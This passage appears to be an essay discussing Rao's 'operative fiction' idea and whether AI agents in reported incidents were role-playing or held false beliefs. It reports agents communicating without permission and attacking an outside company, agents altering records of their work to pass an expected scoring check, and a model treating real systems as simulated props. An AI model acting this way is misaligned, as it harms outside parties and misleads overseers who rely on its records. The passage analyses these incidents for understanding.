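A sceptic can say that the agents were playing a part, because their instructions described a fictional scenario and a model trained on human writing has learned how stories about hackers go. Rao, who writes the newsletter *Contraptions*, compares such agents to Walter Mitty, James Thurber's daydreamer, who imagines himself a great surgeon when he passes a hospital. Rao was writing about a different incident of July 2026, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated without permission during a test and many of them attacked an outside company.

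Rao proposes that an agent's narration is helping to control it if changing only the narration changes how the agent acts. Narration that could be replaced with "working on it" without changing anything is only for show. Rao calls a false story that controls an agent an "operative fiction". The research model's narration passes Rao's test, since the opening that the researchers wrote for it determined whether the model backed off. The results for Mythos 5 are mixed.

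In Rao's best example, the OpenAI agents read a paper about the test and concluded that a correct answer would count only if they had obtained it in the intended way. The scoring included no such check, but the agents ran experiments and altered records of their work to get past the check they expected. This looks like a false belief about the actual world, even if it began as a story, because their preparations make sense only if the check existed.

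The research model also did things that are hard to explain as playing a part. It wrote at length about whether the internet was real and ran tests to find out. When Anthropic's researchers replayed its run with permission to give up if the test was broken, it always gave up soon after losing its assigned target. A model that was only continuing a story about a hacker would have had little reason to question whether the internet was real or to give up, unless the story called for it.

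Even successful pretence depends on beliefs about the actual world. An actor who stabs a colleague with a real knife, thinking it is a prop, has a false belief about the knife even though he knows he is in a play. Similarly, if Mythos 5 was acting out an exercise and took real systems for props, it had a false belief about those systems as well as a true one about the exercise. A defender of the fiction reading can avoid this conclusion only by saying that the model had no view about what its actions affected outside the story. In that case, the line "this website is simulated" was only part of the story and gave the investigators no evidence of what the model took the website to be.
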